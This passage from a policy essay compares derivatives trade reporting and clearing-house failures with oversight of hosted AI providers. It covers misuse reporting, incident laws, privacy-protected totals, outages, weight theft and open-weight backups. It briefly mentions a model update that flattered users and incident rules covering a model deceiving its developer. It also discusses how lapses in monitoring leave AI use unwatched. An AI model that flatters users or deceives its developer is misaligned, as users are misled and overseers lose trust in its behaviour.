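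Much of the recent progress came from regulators contacting firms directly. Starting in late 2024, 18 national regulators followed up 228 reporting problems with 86 firms. A year later, the number of faulty records had at least halved for 149 of these problems. Penalties played a small part. ESMA counts 184,000 reporting parties, but in 2024 national regulators took only two formal measures against firms for breaking the reporting rules, with fines totaling €90,000.

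AI logs would be harder to check than reported trades because a request has no second party with a duty to report it. If a provider's software fails to record a day's traffic, no second report will reveal the gap. A customer may have kept a copy, but one who is misusing the model has reason to withhold it. Regulators could compare a provider's records with those of resellers and cloud companies, but only for requests that pass through them.

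### Legal barriers to reporting and access

Even an accurate report is of little use to an authority that isn't allowed to read it. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) found that legal barriers were still widespread among the board's members six years after G20 leaders agreed that firms should report their trades. The worst problems arose when a firm had to report under a foreign country's rules. Some laws barred the firm from naming the other party, and others barred it from reporting the trade at all. Firms could often get around this by getting the other party's consent, but in some cases they had no lawful way to comply. Some reports therefore omitted the other party's name, a practice known as masking.

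Regulators also had trouble seeing one another's data. In a few countries, only the authority that supervised the repository could use its data. Very few countries had working arrangements for foreign authorities to see the data directly. Many allowed foreign authorities to ask a local authority for it, but the FSB found no example of this working effectively.

The FSB's members agreed to remove the barriers by June 2018 and end masking by the end of that year. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers follow up of 2015 peer review recommendations* (2018) shows that all but three had dealt with the barriers to reporting by that November. Five still allowed masking, typically for 5% of trades or fewer, and twelve had widened other authorities' access or were doing so. Some of these changes were only just in place, nine years after the original commitment.

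AI oversight is likely to face the same difficulty. In the chikungunya case, an authority in the researchers' country might have had the best reason to investigate, but it would have needed records from an American company about people using a third party's platform.

### What the public can see

Publishing trades serves a different purpose from reporting them to regulators. A pension fund that wants a swap can use the published prices of recent trades to judge whether a dealer's offer is fair. It doesn't need to know who made those trades, so the published record can leave out names. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act required firms to report trades in real time for public release.

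Dealers object to immediate publication of large trades. Suppose a dealer agrees to a large swap with a pension fund and wants to pass most of the risk on to other dealers. If those dealers know the size of the trade, they can charge more. The first dealer will expect this and offer the pension fund a worse price. Regulators therefore let firms delay publication of the largest trades.

Britain changed its transparency rules for bond and derivatives trades on 1 December 2025. Its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had concluded that the old system was expensive and provided little meaningful transparency, partly because it covered many bespoke contracts whose prices are of little use in judging other trades. The FCA's *Improving transparency for bond and derivatives markets* (2024) sets out a system with fewer delays, but for derivatives it covers only certain contracts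 under the clearing mandate. Investment firms no longer have to publish private trades in other derivatives.

The new rules also allow firms to withhold the full size of certain large trades until the end of the following quarter. If a dealer makes such a trade on 5 January, the public may not learn its full size until the end of June. Reported credit derivatives trading in Britain fell sharply after the change, and ISDA dropped its usual analysis of credit derivatives trading because the British data was incomplete. In its *Policy Statement for Improving transparency for bond and derivatives markets* (2024), the FCA said it expected the system as a whole to give investors better and faster information and planned to test this with the first six months of data.

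The EU has narrowed publication too. The main publishing services there released 18 million trades in bonds, derivatives and similar products in 2025, down from 82 million in 2024. ESMA attributes most of the fall to new rules that cover fewer derivatives. Regulators still saw more of the market that year because ESMA's own data on derivatives became much more reliable.

### Whether transparency made trading cheaper

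The best evidence that transparency helped customers comes from a rule that has required US firms to trade the most common interest rate swaps on electronic platforms since February 2014. Customers had to request prices from at least two dealers at once, and from at least three starting in October 2014. They could then choose the best offer, while the dealers could not see one another's quotes.

In *Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (2018), Benos, Payne and Vasios measured the effect using trade records from the London clearing house LCH and public US data for January 2013 to September 2014. They compared dollar swaps covered by the rule with similar euro swaps, which were traded mostly by firms the rule did not apply to. If prices became more consistent only for dollar swaps, the rule was the likely cause, since other market changes would probably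 have affected both.

One study found that the spread of prices for similar swaps fell by 12% to 19% more for dollar swaps than for euro swaps, saving customers roughly $3 million to $6 million a day. Customers in the United States also began trading with more dealers, which suggests that competition brought the prices closer together.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The platforms chose which swaps to put forward for the rule, and picked ones that were already easy to trade. The results were somewhat weaker when Benos and colleagues compared the covered dollar swaps with other dollar swaps, perhaps because cheaper trading in one encouraged cheaper trading in the other. Dealers also moved much of their euro trading with each other out of the United States, so the euro market was changing too.

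Clearing itself may have had similar benefits. Loon and Zhong (2014), in *The impact of central clearing on counterparty risk, liquidity, and trading*, studied single-company credit default swaps that dealers had chosen to clear. The price of protection rose when clearing began, perhaps because buyers would pay more for protection that was more likely to pay out. The price also came to depend less on the selling dealer's financial health. Other economists have disputed the finding that clearing raised prices.

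Loon and Zhong also matched cleared contracts with similar uncleared ones and found that trading became easier and more active in the cleared group. They linked this to the additional trade information available after clearing. But clearing was voluntary, so dealers may have picked contracts that were already becoming more popular, and matching can only partly correct for this.

A later study, *Does Dodd-Frank affect OTC transaction costs and liquidity?* (Loon and Zhong, 2016), more clearly separates the effects of publishing trades from the effects of clearing them. It matched price quotes for credit default swap indices with the trade reports that became public under the Act. Trading became easier after publication started. Cleared trades and trades on exchange-like platforms cost less than others, though firms may have chosen their simplest trades for clearing and for these platforms.

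AI users have less to gain from public reports of prices and volumes, because providers already publish their API prices. The public lacks a reliable way to compare how often people misuse each model and how quickly each provider stops them, and these reports would not provide one.

### What leaves an AI provider

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic voluntarily told government authorities and other laboratories what it had found. Recent laws require providers to report some incidents, but only after something has gone seriously wrong. If derivatives rules worked this way, a regulator would learn about a bank's swaps only after they had caused heavy losses.

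California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models that require the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for doing so.

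| Law | Deadline | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents |
| AI Act (EU) | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |

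New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the difference matters less than it seems because developers can't report incidents they haven't discovered. Some of the misuse described earlier lasted for weeks or months before the provider stopped it. If a provider takes 90 days to notice an incident, its report is due by day 105 in California and day 93 in New York.

California defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The chikungunya application would probably not count, because Anthropic's classifier blocked it and nobody was hurt. The French speaker's attacks on political parties and media probably wouldn't count either. The EU's broader definition might cover those attacks if they caused serious harm or breached fundamental rights. US states would therefore not have required providers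 to share most of what they describe in their threat reports.

California also requires large developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state keeps incident reports out of its public records system, but from 2027 it will publish an anonymized annual summary of them. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the state may hear about some that developers missed.

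Overseers learn little from these duties about how open-weight models are used. A developer that publishes its weights may have the same legal duty to report an incident, but it has no usage logs that would help it find one.

### What researchers and evaluators can inspect

An outside researcher with an ordinary account can send a hosted model thousands of requests and study the answers. These show how the public version behaves, including how often it refuses, but not whether the model or a separate filter blocked a request, what the provider recorded or how other people use the service. A researcher who tests dangerous requests also looks much like someone with bad intentions and may lose the account.

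Evaluators who work with a provider can learn more. They may receive a model before its release, or a version without its usual safeguards, which helps them tell whether the model can't do a task or only refuses it. But the provider usually decides how long evaluators have and which tools they can use, and its hosting arrangements can restrict their tests, as happened with Kimi K3.

The EU has stronger powers on paper. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The office may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

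All these forms of access provide information about the model. Even with open weights, researchers can examine all of a model's weights without learning anything about its users. An evaluator can establish that a model can plan a break-in, but only the provider's logs show whether customers have asked it to and how often they succeeded.

### What an AI repository would record

The fixed fields of a swap report, which include the contract's current value, are enough to show what one bank owes another. A similar record of an AI request might give the time, the model, the type of customer, the amount of text and the country. A regulator could tell from this that a university laboratory had asked for 2,000 words, but not whether the answer would help to treat a disease or spread it. To judge the danger, the regulator would need the text of the conversation, so a repository would have to collect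 and read what people write to AI systems.

A more practical repository would record what providers find, including totals that threat reports seldom give. Each provider could file a standard monthly form listing how many accounts it investigated for each kind of misuse, how many it confirmed as misuse, how long the misuse lasted and what it did in response. The provider should also report how many accounts it has and how much of its traffic it cannot examine later because of zero-retention terms.

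Even with a common form, raw counts could mislead. Suppose Provider A finds 200 fraudulent accounts among 2 million, and Provider B finds 50 among 100,000. B appears to have five times as much fraud, at 0.05% against 0.01%. But a regulator that secretly set up test accounts might learn that A catches only 20% of fraud and B catches 90%. Dividing the number of cases found by the share caught gives:

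A: 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 accounts, or 0.05%

B: 50 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 56 accounts, or 0.056%

The two providers have nearly the same rate of fraud, and B looks worse only because it detects a much larger share of it. Without the tests, a public ranking would reward providers for not looking for fraud. The method works only if the test accounts resemble real fraud, which is difficult to ensure for rare or unfamiliar kinds of misuse.

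The history of trade reporting suggests that AI providers should agree on definitions early. The FSB found in 2015 that inconsistent identifiers made it hard for many authorities to combine reports, even within a single country, and the EU got its common file format only in 2024. AI providers could easily repeat this problem. If one provider counts accounts and another counts people, the first will report a smuggler with nine accounts as nine cases and the second will report one.

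Companies that host open-weight models could file the same monthly form as other providers, but nobody would file one for a model running at home. An AI repository would therefore cover much less of the activity outside the central channel than a trade repository does.

### Reporting totals without exposing conversations

Reporting monthly totals is much less intrusive than sharing conversations, but totals can still reveal identities. Suppose a provider reports 120 research institutions with accounts under investigation for biology, and a separate table shows 119 after excluding military institutes. Comparing the two reveals that exactly one military institute is under investigation, which may be enough to identify it in a small country.

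Leaving out small numbers does not solve this, because both totals in the example are large. A stronger method, known as differential privacy, adds a small random amount to each total before publication. The amount depends on a chosen number, ε (epsilon), where a smaller value gives more privacy. If each account adds at most one to a total, including or removing an account changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72. With the most common method, the standard deviation of the added noise, a measure of its typical size, is:

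√2 ÷ ε

With ε at 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 and the noise is typically around 3. A total of 120 might appear as 118 or 123, which hardly affects its usefulness. A reader comparing 120 with 119 learns very little about any one institute.

The protection weakens with each new total that includes the same account. After twelve monthly reports, the factor could grow to 1.65 to the twelfth power, or about 400. To keep it at 1.65 for the whole year, the provider must divide ε by 12, which raises the typical noise to about 34. A regulator could still follow trends in fraud, with thousands of cases a month, but could not distinguish three cases of dangerous biology from the noise. A provider could send exact figures for rare cases to a regulator in confidence and publish only the figures with noise added.

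Neither kind of total would reveal the smuggling scheme, because no provider in that example had noticed anything to count. BIS was publishing totals for the derivatives market long before 2008, but those totals could not show who would lose money if Lehman failed.

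## Failures of clearing houses and of AI providers

In the first quarter of 2026, the London clearing house LCH handled 95.7% of the dollar overnight index swaps that went through clearing houses, or $77.9 trillion of $81.4 trillion. These swaps exchange a fixed interest rate for one that follows the cost of overnight loans. *Q1 2026 cleared rates swap volumes and CCP share*, a market review by the data company Clarus, puts LCH's share of sterling swaps at 99.995%, so banks would have almost nowhere else to clear them if LCH broke down. Yen swaps are among the few with real competition. LCH cleared 59.7% of them and a Japanese clearing house cleared the rest.

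Most firms need client clearing, and few banks offer it. In 2018 the Financial Stability Board found that five bank-affiliated firms held more than 80% of clients' margin for cleared interest rate swaps in the United States, Britain and Japan.

### How concentrated hosted AI is

No authority counts requests to hosted models, so the best figures come from investors with a stake in the result. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies and found that about 56% of their spending on models went to OpenAI. For 2026, they expected OpenAI to have 53% and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%.

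One way to compare the two markets is to ask how likely it is that two dollars of business, picked at random, went to the same firm. The answer is the sum of the squared market shares:

Dollar swaps: 0.957² + 0.043² ≈ 0.92

Hosted AI: 0.53² + 0.18² + 0.18² ≈ 0.35

Menlo's shares give about 0.28. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on notional amounts and the other on spending, but hosted AI is clearly much less concentrated. Many companies also buy from more than one provider. In a panel of about 1,000 companies cited by a16z, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both.

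Individual tasks can depend more heavily on one provider. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, attributes 54% of enterprise coding to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It considers the agent too deeply built into companies' software pipelines to be displaced by a change of model.

The providers depend on cloud companies. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers of computing. Amazon and Microsoft also supply OpenAI, so a customer that pays both AI companies may still rely on one cloud. SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can cancel with just 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

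### Clearing houses that ran out of money

BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts only three failures of clearing houses in the previous fifty years. The earliest, in Paris, followed a sixfold rise in sugar prices in the year to November 1974. Small investors had rushed into sugar futures, which are contracts to buy sugar later at a price agreed now. Nataf, a member of the clearing house, traded for about 600 of these retail clients, and its share of open positions rose from 9% in January to 56% in November. Prices then fell 21% in under two weeks, and about half of Nataf's clients defaulted (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties*, 2021).

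Nataf had missed its margin payments by 25 November, but the clearing house waited a week to declare a default and went on registering Nataf's new trades. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) uses the clearing house's archives to argue that it was betting on a recovery in prices at other people's expense. An invented example shows how such a bet can benefit the owners. A clearing house with $10 million of its own money can close a position now and lose $8 million. If it waits, the loss is equally likely to disappear or to grow to $50 million, for an average of $25 million. The owners can lose only their $10 million, so their average loss from waiting is $5 million, less than the $8 million they would lose by closing now.

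The clearing house then got the government to close the market and tried to settle contracts at the average price of the previous 20 trading days, a price at which Nataf would not have been in default. Sugar professionals offered to buy Nataf's position on terms that would have cost the clearing house less than a third of its capital, but the clearing house refused. A French court later ruled the closure unlawful, and the clearing house never reopened.

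In Kuala Lumpur, the trader Loo Cheng Ghee sold large amounts of palm oil futures. When the clearing house asked his broker to restrict his trading, he spread it across five other brokers. All six brokers defaulted within two days in March 1984 (BIS dates the failure to 1983). Some board members held palm oil positions and reportedly felt too conflicted to act earlier. A year later, trading was still down by more than 95%. The clearing house was the only one in its market and had noticed Loo's position weeks before the default, so in this case a central view of the market was not enough to prevent it.

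Hong Kong's failure followed the October 1987 stock market crash. Three members held half of all the contracts that would gain if shares rose, and the initial margin was about 8% of a contract's value. The market fell 11% in a day. Members failed to pay nearly 30% of the margin they owed, more than the guarantee company behind the clearing house had. The government, brokers and the company's shareholders put together a rescue of about HK$2 billion, half of it public money. In *Central counterparties in crisis*, Cox calls this the only known successful resolution of a clearing house.

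Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden survived a crisis in 2018, but its members paid for most of the losses. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would converge. On 10 September, the gap between them widened by 17 times the usual amount, according to the futures trade association FIA. Nasdaq had given Aas a 50% discount on margin because the two prices usually moved together. BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) explains that Nasdaq had also required no extra margin for a position that was very large for its market.

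Selling the position lost €114 million more than Aas's collateral covered. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this and the other members' default fund paid €107 million, which the members replaced within a week. The fund had held only €74 million in March of that year, and Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) concluded that the buffers would have been too small at that time. That probably overstates the danger, since Nasdaq had further reserves behind the fund.

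By contrast, LCH closed out Lehman's $9 trillion of swaps in 2008 using about a third of Lehman's margin. Lehman's positions largely offset one another and belonged to an even larger market, so other banks were willing to take them on. A small, lopsided position that nobody wants is more dangerous to a clearing house than a huge, balanced one.

The reason for the delay in Paris also applies to AI providers. A provider that finds a flaw in a safeguard immediately loses revenue if it takes the model offline, but people outside the company bear most of the harm if it leaves the model running.

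### Cancelled trades and an overheated data centre

A clearing house can also fail its users while it is still solvent. Early on 8 March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) more than doubled in about five hours, to $101,365 a tonne. The exchange's clearing house calculated that members would owe another $19.75 billion of margin by 9 a.m. and expected at least five of them to default. The LME stopped trading at 8:15. At 12:05 it cancelled all of that day's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion.

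According to *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023), managers that morning considered letting the trades stand but basing margin on the previous day's price, which would have cut the extra margin to $750 million. The head of the clearing house objected that this could leave it with too little collateral. So the exchange cancelled the trades, and two investment funds run by Elliott said they lost $456 million in profits.

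Elliott sued over the cancelled trades and lost, and the LME's *Judicial review* records that the Supreme Court refused a further appeal in January 2025. The exchange's rules, which everyone trading there had accepted, allowed it to cancel trades. The FCA still fined the LME £9.2 million for weak controls. Only junior staff had been on duty overnight, and they had switched off the limits meant to slow sudden price movements.

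AI customers also accept terms that let a provider change or withdraw a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying users after they complained. Users kept their records, but a company that had built a product around one model's behavior could lose months of work if the provider withdrew that model as suddenly.

A building fault can be just as disruptive. On the evening of 27 November 2025, CME halted trading in its futures and options because the data centre in Aurora, Illinois, that housed its systems had overheated. The outage lasted more than 10 hours and affected contracts on gold, oil and US interest rates, as well as markets that CME does not run. *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems* reports that at least one currency trading firm stopped quoting prices because it relied on CME's.

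Staff at the data centre had failed to drain the cooling towers before a freeze, and CME said the attempted repairs made matters worse (Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025)). CyrusOne, the data centre's owner, had told clients about problems at 4:19 that morning (Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025)), some 16 hours before CME announced the halt.

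CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to use it because it expected a short interruption (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, 2025). The choice may have been reasonable, since staying put is better if moving takes three hours and the repair should take one. But if the repair keeps taking longer than expected, an operator can end up waiting all night, which is a good reason to set a time limit in advance.

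### When protection drains cash

In March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets, clearing houses stayed solvent partly by taking much more cash and collateral from their users. Daily variation margin rose from about $25 billion to a peak of $140 billion. Initial margin rose by roughly $300 billion over the month, and members left another $115 billion with clearing houses beyond the required amount. These figures come from BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Review of margining practices* (2022), a study by three groups of international regulators.

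Clearing houses base initial margin partly on how much prices have been moving. In the earlier example, Bank A deposited 2.5%, or $25 million, for a $1 billion swap. If a turbulent week leads the clearing house to ask for 5%, the bank has to find another $25 million although its position has not changed. Every other member gets a similar demand at the same time. Some may sell bonds to raise cash, which pushes down bond prices and leads to further margin calls.

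The full spiral did not occur in 2020. More than half of the clients surveyed saw no significant increase in their need for cash, and clients generally avoided fire sales, partly because central banks supported funding markets. Initial margin on uncleared trades stayed fairly stable because its standard formula is designed to be conservative at all times. Higher margin in calm periods would similarly reduce sudden demands for margin on cleared trades, but it would also make everyday clearing more expensive.

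Regulators have since focused on making margin calls easier to predict. IOSCO (2025), the international body for securities regulators, announced final reports on this in January 2025. According to JD Supra's *International bodies report on effective practices for streamlining variation margin*, the recommended practices cover margin calls during the day and the use of spare collateral to meet them.

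Hosted AI could suffer a similar squeeze if one provider's customers all turned to their backups at once. On a16z's expected shares for 2026, OpenAI has 53% of business spending and everyone else 47%. If spending is a fair guide to use, replacing OpenAI entirely would require the others to provide this much extra capacity:

53 ÷ 47 ≈ 113%

If a provider with more than half of the market failed, the remaining providers would have to more than double what they supply to replace it. Losing a provider with 18% would require 22% more from the rest, which is far more manageable. A backup that works when one company switches to it may therefore fail when all of the failed provider's customers need it at once.

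### How AI providers fail

Most interruptions to AI services have had ordinary causes. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. On 20 October, a timing fault between two automated programs left an internet address blank in Amazon's Virginia cloud. The fault disrupted thousands of services for much of the day, including the AI search engine Perplexity.

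An outage on 18 November 2025 was more instructive because it hit competing providers together. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, uses software to tell people from bots. A database change doubled the size of a file that the software relied on, which crashed the software on Cloudflare's machines around the world. For about three hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although neither provider's models had failed.

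Faulty model updates spread just as widely and are harder to notice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and it started to remove it three days later. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results of automated tests and a trial with users were favourable.

In August 2025 three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting under 1% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first but 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic later said that its tests had missed the decline and that its privacy controls had slowed the search for the cause, because engineers could not freely read the conversations users were complaining about.

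Thieves may take data or the model itself. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations and secret keys. In November 2025 an attacker stole the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used. The attacker did not get any conversations.

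Model weights can also leak through a customer. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked a compressed copy of a model that Mistral had not released. Mistral could change its contracts and cut off the customer, but it could not get the model back.

A provider could also run out of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. Its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A clearing house has no such mismatch between what it owes and what it is owed, as long as its members pay. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and was not close to failure, but if demand fell sharply, it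 would still have to pay for computing it could not sell.

### Losing service and losing oversight

An outage at an AI provider does different damage from a failure of its screening software. During an outage, customers lose the service, but nobody can misuse it, and monitoring resumes when the service does. If the screening software breaks while the model keeps running, the provider can no longer monitor how customers use the model, and customers may not notice anything wrong.

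A provider has to decide in advance what happens when a safeguard fails. The invented provider in an earlier example handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous. If its classifier were down for six hours, blocking everything would stop 2.5 million conversations, while letting everything through would leave about 25 dangerous ones unscreened. The provider could examine its logs later and close accounts, but it could not take back the answers, and it would have no logs to examine for customers with zero-retention terms. Blocking everything is probably the better choice for models with dangerous abilities in biology, but probably not for a homework helper.

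Unlike an outage, the theft of a model's weights leaves customers with their service and the provider with its logs, but the thief runs a copy that no log covers. The loss of oversight lasts as long as the copy does, so nearly all the protection against theft has to come beforehand, through security. A provider's record of keeping its service running is little evidence of whether it can protect its weights. Derivatives clearing has no close equivalent to this kind of theft, since someone who stole LCH's records could not use them to clear swaps.

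An AI provider's insolvency could end both its service and the oversight that its monitored API allows. The administrators would have to raise money for creditors, and the model weights would be among the provider's most valuable assets. A buyer might run the models with weaker safeguards or publish the weights.

### Plans for a clearing house in trouble

| Failure | Remedy in derivatives | Nearest remedy in hosted AI |
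|---|---|---|
| Operator runs out of money | Stress tests, default funds, recovery and resolution plans | Customers arrange a second provider |
| Intermediary fails | Transfer of client positions to another member | Customers move to another reseller or buy directly |
| Systems stop working | Backup site | Second provider on separate infrastructure |
| Operator cancels or withdraws something | Limits in the rulebook, review by courts | Notice periods in contracts |
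| Protective measure harms users | More predictable margin calls | Gradual release of updates, quick reversal |
| Someone steals the model | None needed | Security beforehand, since no remedy works afterwards |

EU law requires a clearing house to hold enough financial resources to survive the default of the two members to which it has the largest exposures, in extreme but plausible conditions. Stress tests check this by applying large price movements to members' actual positions, but the results depend on which movements the clearing house considers plausible. A test of Aas's position in which German and Nordic prices moved together would have shown little risk.

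If the money still runs out, a recovery plan sets out who bears the remaining loss. In the earlier three-bank example, the last $10 million of the $45 million owed to Bank A came from the surviving members' default fund contributions. If those contributions had totaled only $6 million, the plan might have let the clearing house pay A $41 million. The clearing house could then have stayed open for everyone else, but A would have lost part of the protection it paid for.

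In resolution, a public authority takes control, usually because the clearing house's own plan has failed or would do too much harm. The EU passed a law on resolution in 2021. The authority may call on members for more cash, reduce payments to members with gains or end some contracts. It may have to decide within hours. Ending contracts can backfire. In Hong Kong, many traders held shares to offset their futures positions, and if the authorities had cancelled the futures, those traders would have had to sell the shares during a crash.

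When a member bank fails, its clients need another member to take over their positions and margin. This is difficult when five firms hold most of the margin, because each of the others would have to accept many new clients in a crisis and set aside capital for them. The Financial Stability Board reported concerns about this. A client can move much more easily if it already has an account with a second member, although it may have to pay two sets of minimum fees.

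The EU requires some firms to keep such a second route open. Since mid-2025, many EU firms that clear large amounts in London have had to hold a working account at a clearing house inside the EU and be able to use it at short notice. The German clearing house Eurex increased its share of euro swaps from 3.6% to 6.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and Clarus thinks the rule probably helped. LCH still cleared most of the rest, so the rule has produced a usable but much smaller alternative.

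### Backup suppliers for AI

Leaving a failed AI provider is easier in one respect than leaving a failed clearing house, because the customer has no open positions to transfer. But AI models, unlike swaps with the same terms, are not interchangeable, so a bank that changes models has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and check that the new model refuses what it should.

The US Department of War has tried switching AI providers on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, about three months after it broke with the company over military use of Claude. It also promised to stop depending on a single provider. The department had strong reasons to hurry and to advertise its progress, yet up to a third of the work may still not have moved, whereas a hospital whose provider fails overnight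 needs an alternative within minutes.

A second provider helps most if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for:

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.9 hours a year

If both providers also depend on one network company that is down 0.2% of the time, the customer loses service for at least 17.5 hours a year. Buying from both OpenAI and Anthropic would not have helped much during the Cloudflare outage. Customers therefore need to ask which suppliers their providers share, though providers do not always disclose this. They should also regularly send some real work to the backup, because an account unused since the contract was signed may have expired keys, low rate limits or an untested model.

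Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep and test exit plans for suppliers that support their important functions. The Act also lets European authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly by inspecting them, making recommendations and penalising those that withhold information. The authorities' first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare.

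Britain has similar rules, also in force since January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial system, and regulators can then require them to test their resilience and report serious incidents. A year later the Treasury had not named any. Both regimes exist to protect finance, so they would apply to an AI provider only if enough banks and insurers depended on it. They also focus mainly on keeping services running, and a provider could meet that standard while detecting misuse poorly.

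### An open-weight model as backup

A company can also keep an open-weight model ready in case its hosted provider fails. Nobody can withdraw a model the company has already downloaded, and a company that runs the model on its own machines does not need Cloudflare or the provider's cloud. This backup protects against nearly every failure described above, including the provider's bankruptcy.

The drawback of a backup is that the original provider no longer sees requests. How much this matters depends on where the backup runs. If a hosting company runs it, that company can still monitor the traffic, but this brings back some dependence on outside suppliers. If a hospital runs a smaller model itself, it can keep its own logs and decide which staff have access, so the channel would still be monitored.

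If a company uses AI evenly through the year, a backup it uses for 10 hours a year moves only about 0.1% of its activity away from the usual provider. A backup that stays switched on with no logs is a larger risk, because an employee who wants to avoid monitoring could use it at any time.

Keeping an open-weight model as a backup gives criminals nothing new, because they can already download the same weights. If a developer published a more capable model for the sake of resilience, hospitals would have a better backup for occasional outages, but everyone else would also have permanent, unmonitored access to the model. For a model with dangerous abilities, it makes more sense to keep the weights private and let a second host run them under the same safeguards.

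EU authorities can suspend the clearing mandate for a type of derivative, for example if the only clearing house that handles it is about to stop. Banks could then trade it without central clearing but would still have to report each trade, so regulators would keep some oversight. A similar rule for AI would let a hospital switch to an open-weight model in an emergency, provided it kept logs and told its regulator when it switched and when it switched back.

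## Who decides who gets access

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5. The US government had forbidden the company to let foreigners use the model, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

For a customer, being shut out by a provider or a government is a different risk from an outage. A provider loses money during an outage, so it has good reason to restore service quickly. A customer who has been shut out must persuade whoever made the decision to reverse it, or find someone with the power to overrule it. A second supplier may not help if the same authority can restrict both.

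### How banks choose their clearing clients

If the law requires a firm to clear its swaps and no member bank will take it on as a client, the firm cannot trade them. Five bank-affiliated firms held more than 80% of client margin in 2018, so they had considerable influence over who could use the market. The Financial Stability Board found that client margin had grown substantially since the reforms, while the number of firms offering the service had stayed about the same. Some clients that were small or whose positions were mostly on the same side of the market had trouble finding or keeping a bank.

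Fixed costs explain part of this. A bank has to connect each client to the clearing house and monitor its positions, however often the client trades. Suppose this costs $200,000 a year per client and the bank recovers it through a minimum fee. A fund that clears 2,000 swaps a year then pays $100 per swap, while one that clears 10 pays $20,000 per swap.

Capital rules added to the cost. The leverage ratio requires a bank to fund a minimum share of its total exposures with capital, usually at least 3%, however safe those exposures are. Suppose a client's swaps count as a $10 million exposure and the client has posted $10 million of margin. The bank runs little risk, but in 2018 the rule didn't let it subtract the margin from the exposure, so it needed $300,000 of capital. If the margin also sat on the bank's balance sheet, it could count as another exposure and raise the requirement to $600,000.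 To give its shareholders a 10% return on that capital, the bank would have to earn $60,000 a year from this client.

Clients with large one-sided positions posted the most margin, so they were the most expensive to serve. The Board noted that the leverage ratio did not bind many large banks as a whole but could still make them less willing to offer client clearing. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standard, agreed to let client margin reduce the exposure counted in the ratio.

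Lawmakers can also exempt small clients from the duty to clear, because the failure of one would do little damage to the financial system. The EU did this for small financial firms in 2019. It also requires banks that offer client clearing to do so on fair and transparent terms. But the banks do not have to accept any particular client, so a fund that they all turn down has nobody to appeal to.

### Europe's dependence on London

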